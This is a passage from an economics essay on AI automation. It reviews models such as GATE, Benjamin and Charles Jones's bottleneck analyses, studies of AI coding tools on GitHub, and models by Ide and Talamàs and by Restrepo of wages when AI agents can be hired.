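| Early burst | A large burst, then a long tail of harder tasks | Collapse, then recover once capital catches up |

Output grows up to about ten times as fast in the AGI scenarios as under business as usual. The 5- and 20-year timelines come from a remark the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023. They are assumptions, so the scenarios show what would follow from full automation by a given date but provide no evidence for the date.

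Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. With enough of these "nostalgic jobs", wages in the model keep growing even when machines could do everything. Slowing automation also helps workers, but the economy loses a growing fraction of its potential output. If production needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, growth stalls and wages do worse. Automating research has the opposite effect because it raises productivity, which increases the incomes of both workers and owners.

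### From money to effective compute

An index that grows at a fixed rate does not account for investment in chips. In 2023, Tom Davidson's report *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, published by the funder Open Philanthropy, tied the share of tasks AI can do to computing power. At Epoch AI, Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) built his approach into *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), a model of the world economy that anyone can run online. In GATE, investment buys computing power, which automates work, and the extra output pays for more investment.

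The first part of the model converts money into *effective compute*, meaning computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the software. One dollar of hardware supplies H operations a year, and each operation is worth S operations run with software from the start of 2025. One effective operation a year therefore costs 1/(H·S) dollars. H starts at 10^18, based on the price of an H100 chip, and S starts at 1.

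Research raises both. For software, the yearly growth rate is

growth of S = θ · S^(−φ) · X^λ

where X is research spending, θ sets the overall pace, φ is 0.32 and λ is 0.14. Doubling the spending raises the growth rate by only 10%, and each tenfold gain in efficiency cuts it roughly in half. Hardware follows the same formula with a φ of 0.077, so its progress fades more slowly. By default, software efficiency starts out growing by 70% a year and hardware efficiency by 27.5%.

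*GATE* also sets ceilings on software and hardware efficiency, because there are mathematical limits on algorithms and physical limits on chips. The default ceilings are 10,000 times the starting level for software and 100,000 times for hardware, and growth slows as efficiency rises towards them. Once software is 100 times as efficient as in 2025, its efficiency growth falls to about 8% a year unless research spending rises.

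Total effective compute, C, then changes each year by

C · (growth of S) − 0.3 · C + I · H · S

where I is the value of new hardware at its normal price. Better software improves every chip already running, whereas better hardware only helps new purchases. The 0.3 stands for wear and obsolescence. At the starting rates, effective compute would grow by about 40% a year even if nobody bought another chip.

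In the model, buyers who add chips quickly pay more than the normal price, because factories and supply chains take time to expand. By the default formula, adding chips at a yearly rate equal to the whole existing stock costs ten times the normal price, and tripling the stock over a year while replacing worn-out chips costs about 18 times. According to Epoch AI's own later figures, the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025. It is hard to believe that buyers paid anything like that premium, so this part of the model probably makes growth in computing power too expensive.

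### The extensive margin: which tasks AI can do

In *GATE*, the range of tasks AI can do, which economists call the *extensive margin* of automation, depends mainly on the largest training run so far. An AI model can also do harder tasks if it spends longer on each one. By default, a developer can use up to 100,000 times as much computing power to run the model, and each hundredfold increase has the same effect as a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. Running a model for longer can therefore make it as capable as one trained with up to about 316 times as much computing power.

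The share of tasks that AI can do, f, is

f = 0.1 + 0.9 · (log C* − log C_start) / (log C_full − log C_start)

C* is the training run after that adjustment. C_full is the amount of training needed to automate every task, by default 10^36.5 effective operations. C_start is the amount at which AI begins to do more than the 10% of tasks that machines already do. Davidson named the distance between C_start and C_full, measured in factors of ten, the *FLOP gap* (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). With the defaults, C_start is about 10^30.6, the gap is 5.9 factors of ten, and each tenfold increase in training automates another 15% of all tasks. This is the bounded economy from the earlier example, with a different starting share.

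The value of 10^36.5 comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated the requirement from the computing power of the brain and of evolution. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues let users choose any value from 10^33 to 10^41, a 100-million-fold range.

### The intensive margin: how many workers on each task

The *intensive margin* is the amount of AI work on a task that AI can already do. The number of virtual workers on task i is

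N_i = C_i / R_i

where C_i is the computing power that runs AI on the task and R_i is the computing power one worker needs. R_i rises from 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task, roughly what early software needed to read printed characters, to 10^24 for the hardest. The top figure is an estimate for the human brain with a safety margin on top. Every further tenth of the ranking needs about eight times as much computing power per worker.

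These requirements assume that AI has had enough training for the task. With only a tenth of that training, it needs 100 times as much computing power to do the work. The next table gives the requirements in dollars of hardware per worker, at the prices and software efficiency of early 2025.

| Place in the ranking | When AI can first do the task | After training runs grow another 316-fold |
|---|---|---|
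| Halfway | $3.2 million | $32 |
| Three-quarters | $560 million | $5,600 |
| Hardest task | $100 billion | $1 million |

So AI may be able to do a task for years before it becomes cheaper than a person. Progress in chips and software shortens the wait, since the costs in both columns fall as H and S rise. Even the million dollars for the hardest task is far above the $15,000 per worker that Erdil and Besiroglu used, mostly because of the safety margin.

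More training makes the best AI more capable and later makes workers cheaper, but it takes chips away from running workers today.

### From output back to investment

The economy combines work and capital in a Cobb–Douglas function:

Y = A · W^0.65 · K^0.35

W combines the work done on all tasks, human and virtual, with a σ of about 0.6. This value is based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which differs from how easily one task replaces another. Productivity, A, stays constant, so all growth comes from adding workers and capital. Once AI can do every task, investment can build every kind of worker, and the economy grows much as it does in Erdil and Besiroglu's accumulation model.

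Each year an imaginary planner divides output between consumption, chips, ordinary capital, hardware research and software research, and divides the chips between training AI and running it. The planner aims to maximise the value of present and future consumption, with future consumption discounted by 5% a year. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how much computing power full automation will take.

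Such a planner has reason to invest heavily years before AI earns much, and counts every benefit of research, including those that go to competitors. A real company does neither, so Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues expect the basic version to overstate how fast AI develops. They offer two optional corrections.

One makes the planner undervalue research (by a factor of eight by default). If this cut research spending to an eighth of what it would otherwise be, progress in chips and software would slow by only about a quarter, because λ is so low.

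The other correction makes the planner unsure whether automation will stall. The planner considers several curves that are identical up to a point, after which all but one level off short of full automation. The planner invests more cautiously at first, then increases investment as larger training runs rule out the pessimistic curves. The true curve always reaches 100%, however, so this correction can delay full automation but can't prevent it.

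### Which dates follow from the defaults

The dates *GATE* produces depend on the user's inputs, and its paper endorses no central forecast. The defaults allow a rough calculation if effective training compute grows at a constant rate. The paper puts recent growth in training compute at 100,000-fold per decade, or about threefold a year. It also cites a gain of about 2.5-fold a year from better algorithms, which brings growth in effective compute to about eightfold a year.

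| Training needed for full automation | AI can do half of all tasks | AI can do all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 2027–2030 | 2030–2034 |
| 10^36.5 (default) | 2030–2035 | 2034–2041 |
| 10^41 | 2034–2041 | 2039–2050 |

The earlier date in each cell assumes eightfold growth and the later one threefold. The dates don't come from the simulator, in which investment responds to what AI earns. Eightfold growth couldn't last much more than a decade, because software would reach its ceiling.

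The size of the FLOP gap determines how long the transition takes once it has begun. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues define the gap as a fraction of the distance from the largest training run of early 2025 to full automation, ranging from 0.4 to 0.8, with a default of 0.55. With the default requirement of 10^36.5 FLOP, AI goes from doing 10% of tasks to doing half in two to eight years across that range. The estimate agrees with Barak's claim about a decade, but it leaves out adoption by employers.

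*GATE* also implies a rough upper limit on growth. Output rises about 4.4-fold if AI goes from 10% of tasks to half, virtual workers are plentiful on those tasks, displaced people move freely to other work, and capital keeps pace. On the default path to 2030–2035, this means growth of 16–31% a year. Under the model's option in which people who lose their task never find another, the same calculation gives 9–18%. Real labour markets fall between these two cases, but the model has no setting for that.

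### What could be wrong with the ranking

Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence for many of their inputs. They list many simplifications, some of which make automation look too fast and others too slow.

Training may hit a physical limit first. The paper cites research suggesting that the time needed to move data between chips could severely restrict training runs beyond 10^28 to 10^31 actual operations. With software at its default ceiling and the longest possible running time, a run of 10^31 operations could still automate every task, but a run of 10^28 would automate only about 70% of them. The paper gives the software ceiling as 100,000 in one place and 10,000 in another, and the higher value raises the 70% to 85%. Under such a limit, AI would still be the main source of labour by share of tasks, but people would keep a large part of the work for as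 long as the limit held.

The model also leaves out limits on data. AI companies may run short of text to train on, and tasks that involve the physical world need data that is expensive to collect. But the model also ignores AI's contribution to science and technology in general, which probably makes its growth figures too low.

A more basic objection is that difficulty may not be a single scale. *GATE* doesn't distinguish between manual and mental work, so it ranks a plumber's tasks and a translator's on the same scale. Some better algorithms may only reduce the compute needed for existing abilities, and others may only add new abilities, but effective compute treats both as the same kind of progress. *GATE* also assumes a sharp boundary between the tasks AI can do and those it can't, although Mertens and colleagues found no such cutoff for task length. If the same is true of difficulty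 in general, no training run would mark the point at which AI takes over a given task.

The model also does not produce wages, prices or interest rates. This makes it harder to test, because investors who expected explosive growth would probably move interest rates long before the growth arrived.

### A simpler model with the timeline put in by hand

*If it can be done by AI, it probably will be*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents an interactive model of mental work. The user enters how the share of tasks AI can do will change over time, and the model does not derive this from computing power. It divides tasks into five levels of difficulty. For each level, the user sets the share AI can do at the start, the share it will eventually be able to do, and the timing and steepness of the S-shaped curve between them. Other inputs include the speed of adoption, the supply and cost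 of computing power, and how much extra work people will want when it gets cheaper.

Each level also has a number of tokens AI needs to do one hour of human work. The table below combines those numbers with Epoch AI's estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day for OpenAI in 2025 and an assumed price of $1 per million tokens.

| Level of work | Tokens per hour of human work | Cost per hour | Eight-hour workers from OpenAI's tokens |
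|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 100,000 | $0.10 | 24 million |
| Standard | 1 million | $1 | 2.4 million |
| Complex | 10 million | $10 | 240,000 |
| Expert | 100 million | $100 | 24,000 |
| Frontier | 10 billion | $10,000 | 240 |

Computing power rarely limits automation in this model because most people do work that needs few tokens. Only the hardest work is expensive to automate, and few people do it. In the model, only 5% of workers are capable of frontier work and 20% are capable of expert work. Improving chips and algorithms also keep lowering the cost of automating work at every level of difficulty.

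The author admits to pulling most of the token figures "out of thin air and intuition" and includes a scenario in which they are a thousand times higher. If the capacity to run agents kept growing 4.6-fold a year, as it did up to mid-2026, it would make up for even a thousandfold error in about four and a half years.

In the post's fastest run, total work explodes by 2030, and by 2034 essentially no people are left doing mental work. Even then, the virtual workers use well under the full supply of computing power. In a slower run, job losses don't begin until the late 2030s. In a third run, AI does most of the work in 2040, but everyone who wants a job still has one and wages are still rising. In that run's early years, the limited range of tasks AI can do, not a shortage of chips, holds back further automation.

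The 2034 run almost certainly differs from the slower one because it uses a different timeline for what AI can do. In a made-up example, AI will eventually be able to do all tasks, and the odds that it can do a given task grow 2.7-fold a year. If AI can do half of all tasks in 2030, it can do 98% of them in 2034, but if it only reaches half in 2038, it can do 2% in 2034. No plausible change in the supply of chips has an effect that large here. The share of tasks AI can eventually do also matters, because people keep some work indefinitely if that share levels off at 90%.

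The author calls the model an aid to intuition, not a forecast, and its date of 2034 depends on a timeline entered by hand. *GATE* instead derives its timeline from computing power, but its result depends on a requirement that nobody knows to within a factor of a million.

Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, whose discussion with the author led to the post, disputes the model's assumptions that AI and people are perfect substitutes on any task AI can do, and that the tasks in a job are separable, so an employer can hand some to AI and leave the rest. In many jobs, one badly done step spoils the whole product. The steps left to people then become more valuable as AI improves the others, and workers are much harder to replace until AI can do the entire job. The author accepts that this would raise wages and delay replacement, but replies that employers will use AI once it can do every part of a job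 more cheaply than a person.

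## Tasks that AI cannot do and how they limit the rest

Krier's objection that one badly done step can spoil a whole product also applies to entire economies. A new house needs a design, wiring and a roof. If AI supplied unlimited free designs, builders would still finish only as many houses as the electricians and roofers could manage. Economists call these scarce tasks *bottlenecks* or *weak links*, and models that treat AI and human workers as perfect substitutes leave them out. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to these bottlenecks.

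### The ceiling on productivity

The Windows on Theory post reduces the problem to one formula, a simplified version of a model by the economist Benjamin Jones. If people alone can do a share u of the tasks, and AI is λ times as productive as people on the rest, productivity rises by a factor of

1 / (u + (1 − u)/λ)

Suppose a project takes 100 hours. AI takes over tasks that used to fill 75 of those hours and does them ten times as fast. The share of the original hours spent on tasks it cannot do, u, is 0.25. The project now takes 25 + 7.5 = 32.5 hours, so about 3.1 projects can be done in the time one used to take. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 25 hours would limit the gain to fourfold, and in general the limit is 1/u.

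| Share of tasks left to people (u) | Gain if λ is 10 | Gain if λ is 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 25% | 3.1 times | 3.9 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 3% | 7.9 times | 25 times | 33 times |

If people still do a quarter of the tasks, making AI ten times better at its own tasks (raising λ from 10 to 100) adds only 26% to output. Cutting the human share from 25% to 10% adds 71%, even if λ stays at 10.

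### What a tenfold gain requires

Benjamin Jones (2025) built the full model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* to work out how much AI could speed up research on a fixed budget. The speed-up depends on the share of research tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how easily one task can replace another (σ, which he sets at 0.5 in his main examples). The model also lets a laboratory move money between tasks, so it can spend the savings from automated work on more people for the rest.

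The laboratory in his example starts with machines doing half of the tasks and taking a third of the budget. Machines then become λ times as productive as before, and people keep only a share ρ of the tasks they used to do. Research speeds up by a factor of

9 / [(2 − ρ)/√λ + 2ρ]²

Barak gives the same expression but warns that he might have misread the mathematics. His reading is correct, because Jones's general equation reduces to exactly this expression for these starting values. However, ρ is a share of today's *human* tasks. Machines already do half of all tasks, so the unautomated share of all tasks, u, is half of ρ.

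| Share of their current tasks that people keep (ρ) | Unautomated share of all tasks (u) | λ needed for research to go ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | No λ is high enough |
| 40% | 20% | 116 |
| 30% | 15% | 24 |
| 20% | 10% | 11 |
| 0% | 0% | 4.4 |

For a large speedup, machines have to become more productive and also take over more tasks. Research would go 2.25 times as fast if machines became infinitely productive but took over no new tasks, or if they took over every task but were no more productive than today's machines. If they took over 80% of the human tasks and became ten times as productive, research would go 9.6 times as fast.

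Jones applies this to a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that data centres will hold the equivalent of a country of geniuses. If more than half of today's human research tasks can't be done inside a computer, even an unlimited number of such geniuses would not make research ten times as fast. Jones therefore expects AI to speed up mathematics and software design much more than drug development or particle physics, where much of the work is experimental.

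Faster research in a few fields would also do less for the whole economy than for those fields. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck". If progress became ten times as fast in half of the economy and didn't change in the other half, the simple formula gives an overall gain of 1.8-fold.

These results depend on σ being low. In an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, Jones and a co-author found that tasks held one another back in all of them, with a typical σ of about 0.5. But they measured the effect of varying the people on a team, and varying the machines could have a different effect. Jones also points out that computers can now do regression calculations in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains that this is because people still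 have to decide which calculation to run and which hypothesis to test.

A gain far below tenfold would still matter. Benjamin Jones calculates that if AI raised productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards would be about 50 times today's level in 150 years.

### How fast machines have taken over tasks

Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure how quickly u has fallen. For each industry, they had a language model list tasks that were essential throughout the period, such as planting seed on a farm, and judge whether machines did each one in each decade. In American private business, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

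Machines therefore took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. The rate was 1.6% in retail and 4.2% in computer and electronics manufacturing. The next table compares those rates with Barak's. Its last column uses Benjamin Jones's condition and assumes, as Barak does, that λ grows tenfold a year.

| Pace | Remaining tasks automated per year | From half of tasks automated to 31/32 | Until research goes ten times as fast |
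|---|---|---|---|
| US private business, 1950–2023 | 1.7% | 163 years | 44 years |
| Computers and electronics, 1987–2017 | 4.2% | 66 years | 18 years |
| Barak's cautious figure | 9% | 29 years | 8 years |
| Barak's fast figure | 75% | 2 years | Just over 1 year |

Even Barak's cautious figure is more than five times the historical pace. At his fast pace, AI would automate in one year about as large a fraction of the remaining tasks as American business automated in 73 years. The growth of λ matters far less. If λ only doubled each year, the eight years in the third row would become nine.

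Past machines usually did one thing, such as harvesting grain, so engineers had to design, build and sell a new machine for almost every task. For u to fall as fast as Barak suggests, one AI system would have to learn many unrelated tasks at once, and employers would have to reorganise work around it within months. Language models do learn many tasks at once, but nothing in the historical record shows employers reorganising that quickly, and software alone can't do physical tasks.

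The historical rate of automation is uncertain because it comes from a language model's judgements about tasks as far back as 1920. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary. They also use the rate to estimate how fast machines improve relative to people, and get at least 3.6 percentage points a year. If the true rate were half as high, that estimate would fall to 0.1 points.

They then simulate the future, with automation and research each speeding up the other. If the economy follows its historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at today's growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth nears 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The formula no longer describes a real economy once incomes are infinite,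 but the slow start is informative, since it lasts decades even when nearly every assumption favours rapid automation.

A blog post, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), replies that growth will be at least 30% a year by 2040 because automation will happen earlier than Charles Jones allows for. The disagreement is largely about how fast u falls, which is where Barak's own figures differ most.

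### Code that waits for people

Software development is a good place to look for bottlenecks because the output of each stage is easy to count. Programmers write lines of code and save related changes together as a *commit*. They then open a *pull request* to ask colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the shared program. Occasionally they publish a *release* for users.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because many developers now use AI without leaving any public sign of it. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that work alone.

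| Stage | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180% rise in commits came with only a 30% rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort needed at the next. If the two start out equally important and human effort at the next stage stays the same, an unlimited supply of code raises that stage's output by only 26%.

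They also checked whether people used the extra software. From mid-2025, new apps appeared faster in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

The study covers only public projects, so it misses most software that companies write for themselves. Lines of code are a poor measure of work, since an AI tool can write ten lines where one would do. The result for releases comes from the minority of developers who had published something shortly before adopting a tool. Developers also tend to try new tools when they are busy, which could inflate the gains, but the same method found very small effects for two tools that don't use AI. All the adopters had started using the tools by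 December 2025, so the study provides little evidence about the stronger agents of 2026.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem at a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, comparing each developer's output before and after they started to use AI.

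The firm came close to its target in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with experience, until it had doubled after roughly nine months. Longer working time explains at most a fifth of the increase, and the new pull requests were larger than the old ones. The gain was concentrated in newer projects and barely visible in old ones.

The extra code roughly doubled the number of pull requests each reviewer handled, and more reviewers approved changes without comment. Within months, automated tools were reviewing more pull requests than people were. Yet the firm did not have to undo or repair merged changes any more often.

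Human review came under strain, as the theory of bottlenecks predicts, but the firm coped by reviewing less carefully and letting software do more of the checking. Either the old reviews caught little that mattered, or the damage from lighter review will take longer to appear. Demirer and colleagues also found a large increase in pull requests, with gains that shrank at later stages. He and colleagues did not measure those stages, so the doubling conflicts less with Demirer and colleagues' figures than it first seems to.

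The firm was also an unusually favourable case, as it did not limit AI use and its developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Automated review may not help as much elsewhere. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI to review code did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume. One company in that paper, StrongDM, forbids human review of its agents' code.

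### Work that needs a body

Physical work is probably the largest part of u. Jones and Tonetti list jobs that people seem likely to keep for at least several decades, and most require someone to be physically present: rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

They also estimate what AI could add without such work. Labour receives about two-thirds of US output, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive tasks, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer. The other half, about a third of output, pays for in-person work. The even split is a round figure they assumed rather than measured. If in-person jobs pay less than average, they make up more than half of all employment.

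If AI became infinitely productive at every cognitive task, output would rise by only 18% with a σ of 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. It would rise by 50% with a σ of 0.5 and by 84% with 0.6, roughly the value in *GATE*. Jones and Tonetti defend their low value partly with the history of computers. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, but the share of US business income that goes to computers and related technology has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. If computers could easily replace other inputs, their share would have risen as they became more plentiful.

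The 18% figure excludes anything that displaced office workers go on to produce. If they all moved into in-person work and did it as well as the people already there, output would rise by about 48%. That is generous, since an accountant, for example, would need time to retrain as an electrician.

Robots could remove this limit, but software improves faster than factories can build machines. In late 2025, Barak saw no fundamental reason why the complexity of tasks robots can do should grow much more slowly than it does for other AI systems, but he knew of no data on the question. He expected robots to get cheaper more slowly than software because they cost more to produce and are harder to deploy. He thought manufacturing robots in large numbers could remain a bottleneck even if the best ones improved as fast as the best AI models.

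Suppose half of the work of America's 160 million workers is physical, and robots are to do half of that within ten years. If each robot does as much per hour as a person and runs 80 hours a week, this would take roughly 20 million robots. The table assumes that none wears out.

| Growth in yearly production | Robots built in year 1 | Robots built in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 million | 2 million |
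| 20% | 770,000 | 4 million |
| 50% | 180,000 | 6.8 million |
| 100% | 20,000 | 10 million |

At $100,000 each, the 10 million robots built in the final year of the table's bottom row would cost $1 trillion, about a quarter of a year's US investment on Erdil and Besiroglu's figures. That is expensive but possible, and timing is the harder problem. If production starts at 20,000 and doubles every year, half of the robots arrive in the tenth year, and people still do nearly all physical work for most of the decade. If robots worked at half human speed, every number in the table would double. With better algorithms, companies can run more virtual workers on chips they already own, but better algorithms cannot add robots.

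### Why the limits may move

Automating the remaining human tasks becomes more valuable as everything else gets cheaper. In Benjamin Jones's model with a σ of 0.5, if AI does three-quarters of the tasks at a hundredth of what people cost for the same work, the quarter left to people takes 77% of the budget. A company that could automate part of that quarter would have a very large market, so investors have a strong reason to fund the attempt. At the firm He and colleagues studied, automated code review spread within months of the mandate, once reviewers had fallen behind.

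Jones and Tonetti's history supports this argument too. They calculate that American business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if it had never extended machines to new tasks in that period. Most of the growth came from removing bottlenecks, but that took decades. High returns attract money to a problem but don't guarantee a solution, and they do little where the law or customers require a person to do the work.

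People can also move to the tasks that AI does not do. The next table shows how far output can rise if AI does three-quarters of all tasks without limit.

| σ | Ceiling if displaced people stay idle | Ceiling if they all move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | 4 times |
| 0.3 | 1.8 times | 7.2 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 16 times |

Moving all workers into the tasks AI can't do multiplies the ceiling by four, because four times as many people then do that quarter of the work. The simple formula's ceiling of 1/u is therefore too low if tasks can partly replace one another and people can change jobs easily, and too high if tasks can't replace one another and displaced workers find no other work.

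AI can become the main source of labour under any of these ceilings. If output needs every task in fixed proportions and AI can do three-quarters of them, the American economy can use up to 480 million virtual workers alongside its 160 million people. AI then does 75% of all work, but output can at most quadruple. At the halfway point, with u at 50%, output can at most double. A doubling over ten years is growth of about 7% a year, more than three times the usual American rate per person but far below the 30% that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive.

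Barak's claim about labour can therefore be true even if bottlenecks rule out explosive growth. Physical work is a bigger problem for the claim. If more than half of today's tasks need someone to be present and robots arrive late, AI can't do most of today's tasks within the decade. It could still account for more than half of worker equivalents, but only if people bought far more of the desk work that AI can do.

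## What people do and earn when AI agents can be hired

Two economic models from 2025 examine which jobs people would hold and what they would earn if firms could choose between hiring a person and renting an AI agent. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, give all AI agents the same level of knowledge and work out where firms would place them. Restrepo goes further and assumes that AI can do every kind of work. In both models, people can keep their jobs even when AI does most of the work, but each result depends on a strong assumption.

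### A firm of workers and solvers

Ide and Talamàs model office work such as customer support or drafting contracts. Each job comes with a problem whose difficulty is a random number between 0 and 1. A person with knowledge z can solve it if its difficulty is below z, so someone with a z of 0.4 can solve 40% of problems alone. A job produces one unit of output if its problem is solved and nothing otherwise.

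Firms can have two levels. *Workers* take on the jobs and bring the problems they can't solve to a *solver*, who knows more. Each question costs the solver a fraction h of the time a whole job takes, even if the solver doesn't know the answer. One solver can therefore support

n = 1 / (h · (1 − z))

workers with knowledge z. If h is 0.5, a solver can support two workers who know nothing, four who can solve half of their problems, or 20 who can solve nine-tenths.

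In this model, AI turns computing power into agents that can do whatever a person with the same knowledge can do. A firm can use an agent as a worker or a solver, or let it work alone. The agents' quality is their knowledge, and the amount of compute determines how many there are. Unlike in Barak's model, more agents can't make up for lower quality, because a million agents with knowledge 0.4 would all fail at a problem of difficulty 0.6.

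Ide and Talamàs assume that compute is so plentiful that there are more agents than people can work with. The surplus agents work alone, and an agent with knowledge 0.4 produces 0.4 units on average. Competition sets every agent's rent at that amount. Adding more compute then raises output without changing anyone's pay, but an increase in the agents' knowledge changes almost everyone's pay.

### Basic and advanced agents

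Agents are *basic* if they know as much as people who were workers before AI, and *advanced* if they know as much as people who were solvers. Ide and Talamàs use a basic agent with knowledge 0.425 and an advanced agent with knowledge 0.85 as examples. They set h at 0.5 and assume people's knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The figures below follow from their equations.

| | Before AI | Basic agents | Advanced agents |
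|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of a person with knowledge 0 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Pay of a person with knowledge 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Pay of a person with knowledge 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.85 |
| Pay of a person with knowledge 1 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Average pay | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| People who are workers under a solver | 76% | 43% | 85% |
| People who earn more than before AI | – | 39% | 69% |

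Basic agents compete with human workers and push people towards harder problems. The most knowledgeable solvers leave their human staff to lead teams of three or four agents. Less knowledgeable people, who used to be workers, replace them as solvers. The person helping a worker with no knowledge can now solve 53% of problems, down from 76%. That worker's pay falls by a quarter, while pay at the very top rises by 27%.

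Advanced agents have the opposite effect on jobs. They answer questions for the least knowledgeable third of people. Those with knowledge below about 0.19 gain from better help. The rest of that third used to have solvers who knew more than the agents, but they gain too, because an agent costs less than those solvers did. A person with knowledge 0.85 used to earn a premium as a solver but now earns only what it costs to rent an agent, 15% less than before. The top 5% still gain because they can lead teams of 13 agents that rarely need help. More knowledgeable agents would hurt some of that 5% too, but a person with knowledge 1 would lose only if the agents also knew everything.

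On these numbers, average pay rises by 10% with basic agents but by only 3% with advanced ones. Advanced agents working alone produce twice as much as basic ones, but that output goes to the owners of the compute. Ide and Talamàs point out that the same AI could be basic in a rich country, where only very knowledgeable people are solvers, and advanced in a poorer one.

In the basic case, compute becomes plentiful at just over one agent per person. AI then supplies more than half of all worker equivalents, but everyone still has a job. Ide and Talamàs put the number of American knowledge workers at over 100 million, so the threshold would be around 104 million agents. By the earlier estimate, American hardware could run the equivalent of 23 to 120 million full-time workers by the end of 2027, so compute would be plentiful by then only near the top of that range. With ten agents per person,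 people would earn the same as with two, but they would receive only about 15% of income.

Full employment in this model depends on the assumption that there is always more work than people and agents can do. In an extension without this assumption, everyone who knows less than the agents loses their job. On the numbers above, that would be 43% of people if the agents are basic and 85% if they are advanced. In this model, therefore, AI can do most of the work without causing mass unemployment, but only if demand for office work grows about as fast as the supply of agents.

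### Agents that can only advise

Firms might use AI only as an assistant, because it is too unreliable to work alone or because the law forbids it to. Ide and Talamàs call such AI *non-autonomous*. It can answer workers' questions but can't take on a job itself.

If compute is still plentiful, some of it now goes unused, so its rent falls to zero. A worker helped by an agent then keeps everything the two produce. With agents of knowledge 0.425, a person with no knowledge earns 0.43, compared with 0.36 before AI and 0.27 when the agents can work alone. With agents of knowledge 0.85, the same person earns 0.85, twice as much as with autonomous agents. People near the top earn less than they would with autonomous agents, because an assistant can't do their routine work for them.

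Total output is lower than with autonomous agents, but all of it goes to people. A rule that kept AI in an advisory role would therefore reduce inequality but also lower output somewhat. The zero rent is an extreme case, since real chips cost money, but Ide and Talamàs find that the results also hold when the price of compute is slightly above zero.

They use the distinction to reconcile conflicting evidence. Trials of AI assistants, such as one by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in a customer support centre, found that the least skilled staff gained most. But Berger and colleagues found that, after ChatGPT's release, employers advertised fewer entry-level office jobs and more executive ones. The first result fits assistants and the second fits basic autonomous agents. The advertisements are weaker evidence than the trials because other things also changed in the job market in those years.

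### Essential and accessory work

Restrepo's agents have no fixed level of knowledge, and he assumes the supply of compute will keep growing. He includes physical work by counting the energy and machines that AI controls as part of compute.

He divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work has to expand, or become ever more valuable, for the economy to keep growing. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and doing science. The economy can keep growing without more of the other kind, such as crafts, hospitality and live performance. The final chapter calls this *supplementary* work, but critics mostly still use *accessory* work, the term from an earlier draft, *We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025).

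In his model, AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work, so people and AI don't fully specialise as countries might when they trade. This is because the amount of work people can do is roughly fixed, while compute keeps growing. If people alone did some essential task, that task would become scarce as the rest of the economy grew. At some point, compute would be more valuable doing that task than anything else.

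### Why compute caps pay

Suppose it takes four chips to match one surveyor, and each chip could earn $5 an hour doing something else. An employer will not pay the surveyor more than $20 an hour, because renting the chips would then be cheaper. If she earned less than $20, a rival could offer her more and put the four chips to better use, so her wage settles at $20. In general, a person's wage equals the compute needed to replicate their work multiplied by what a unit of compute can earn elsewhere. The cost of making a chip doesn't enter the formula directly.

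In a small invented economy, 100 people produce only houses. Each house needs one unit of design and one unit of building, and a person can do one unit of either in a year. Without AI, 50 people design and 50 build. They finish 50 houses a year, so each person earns half a house a year.

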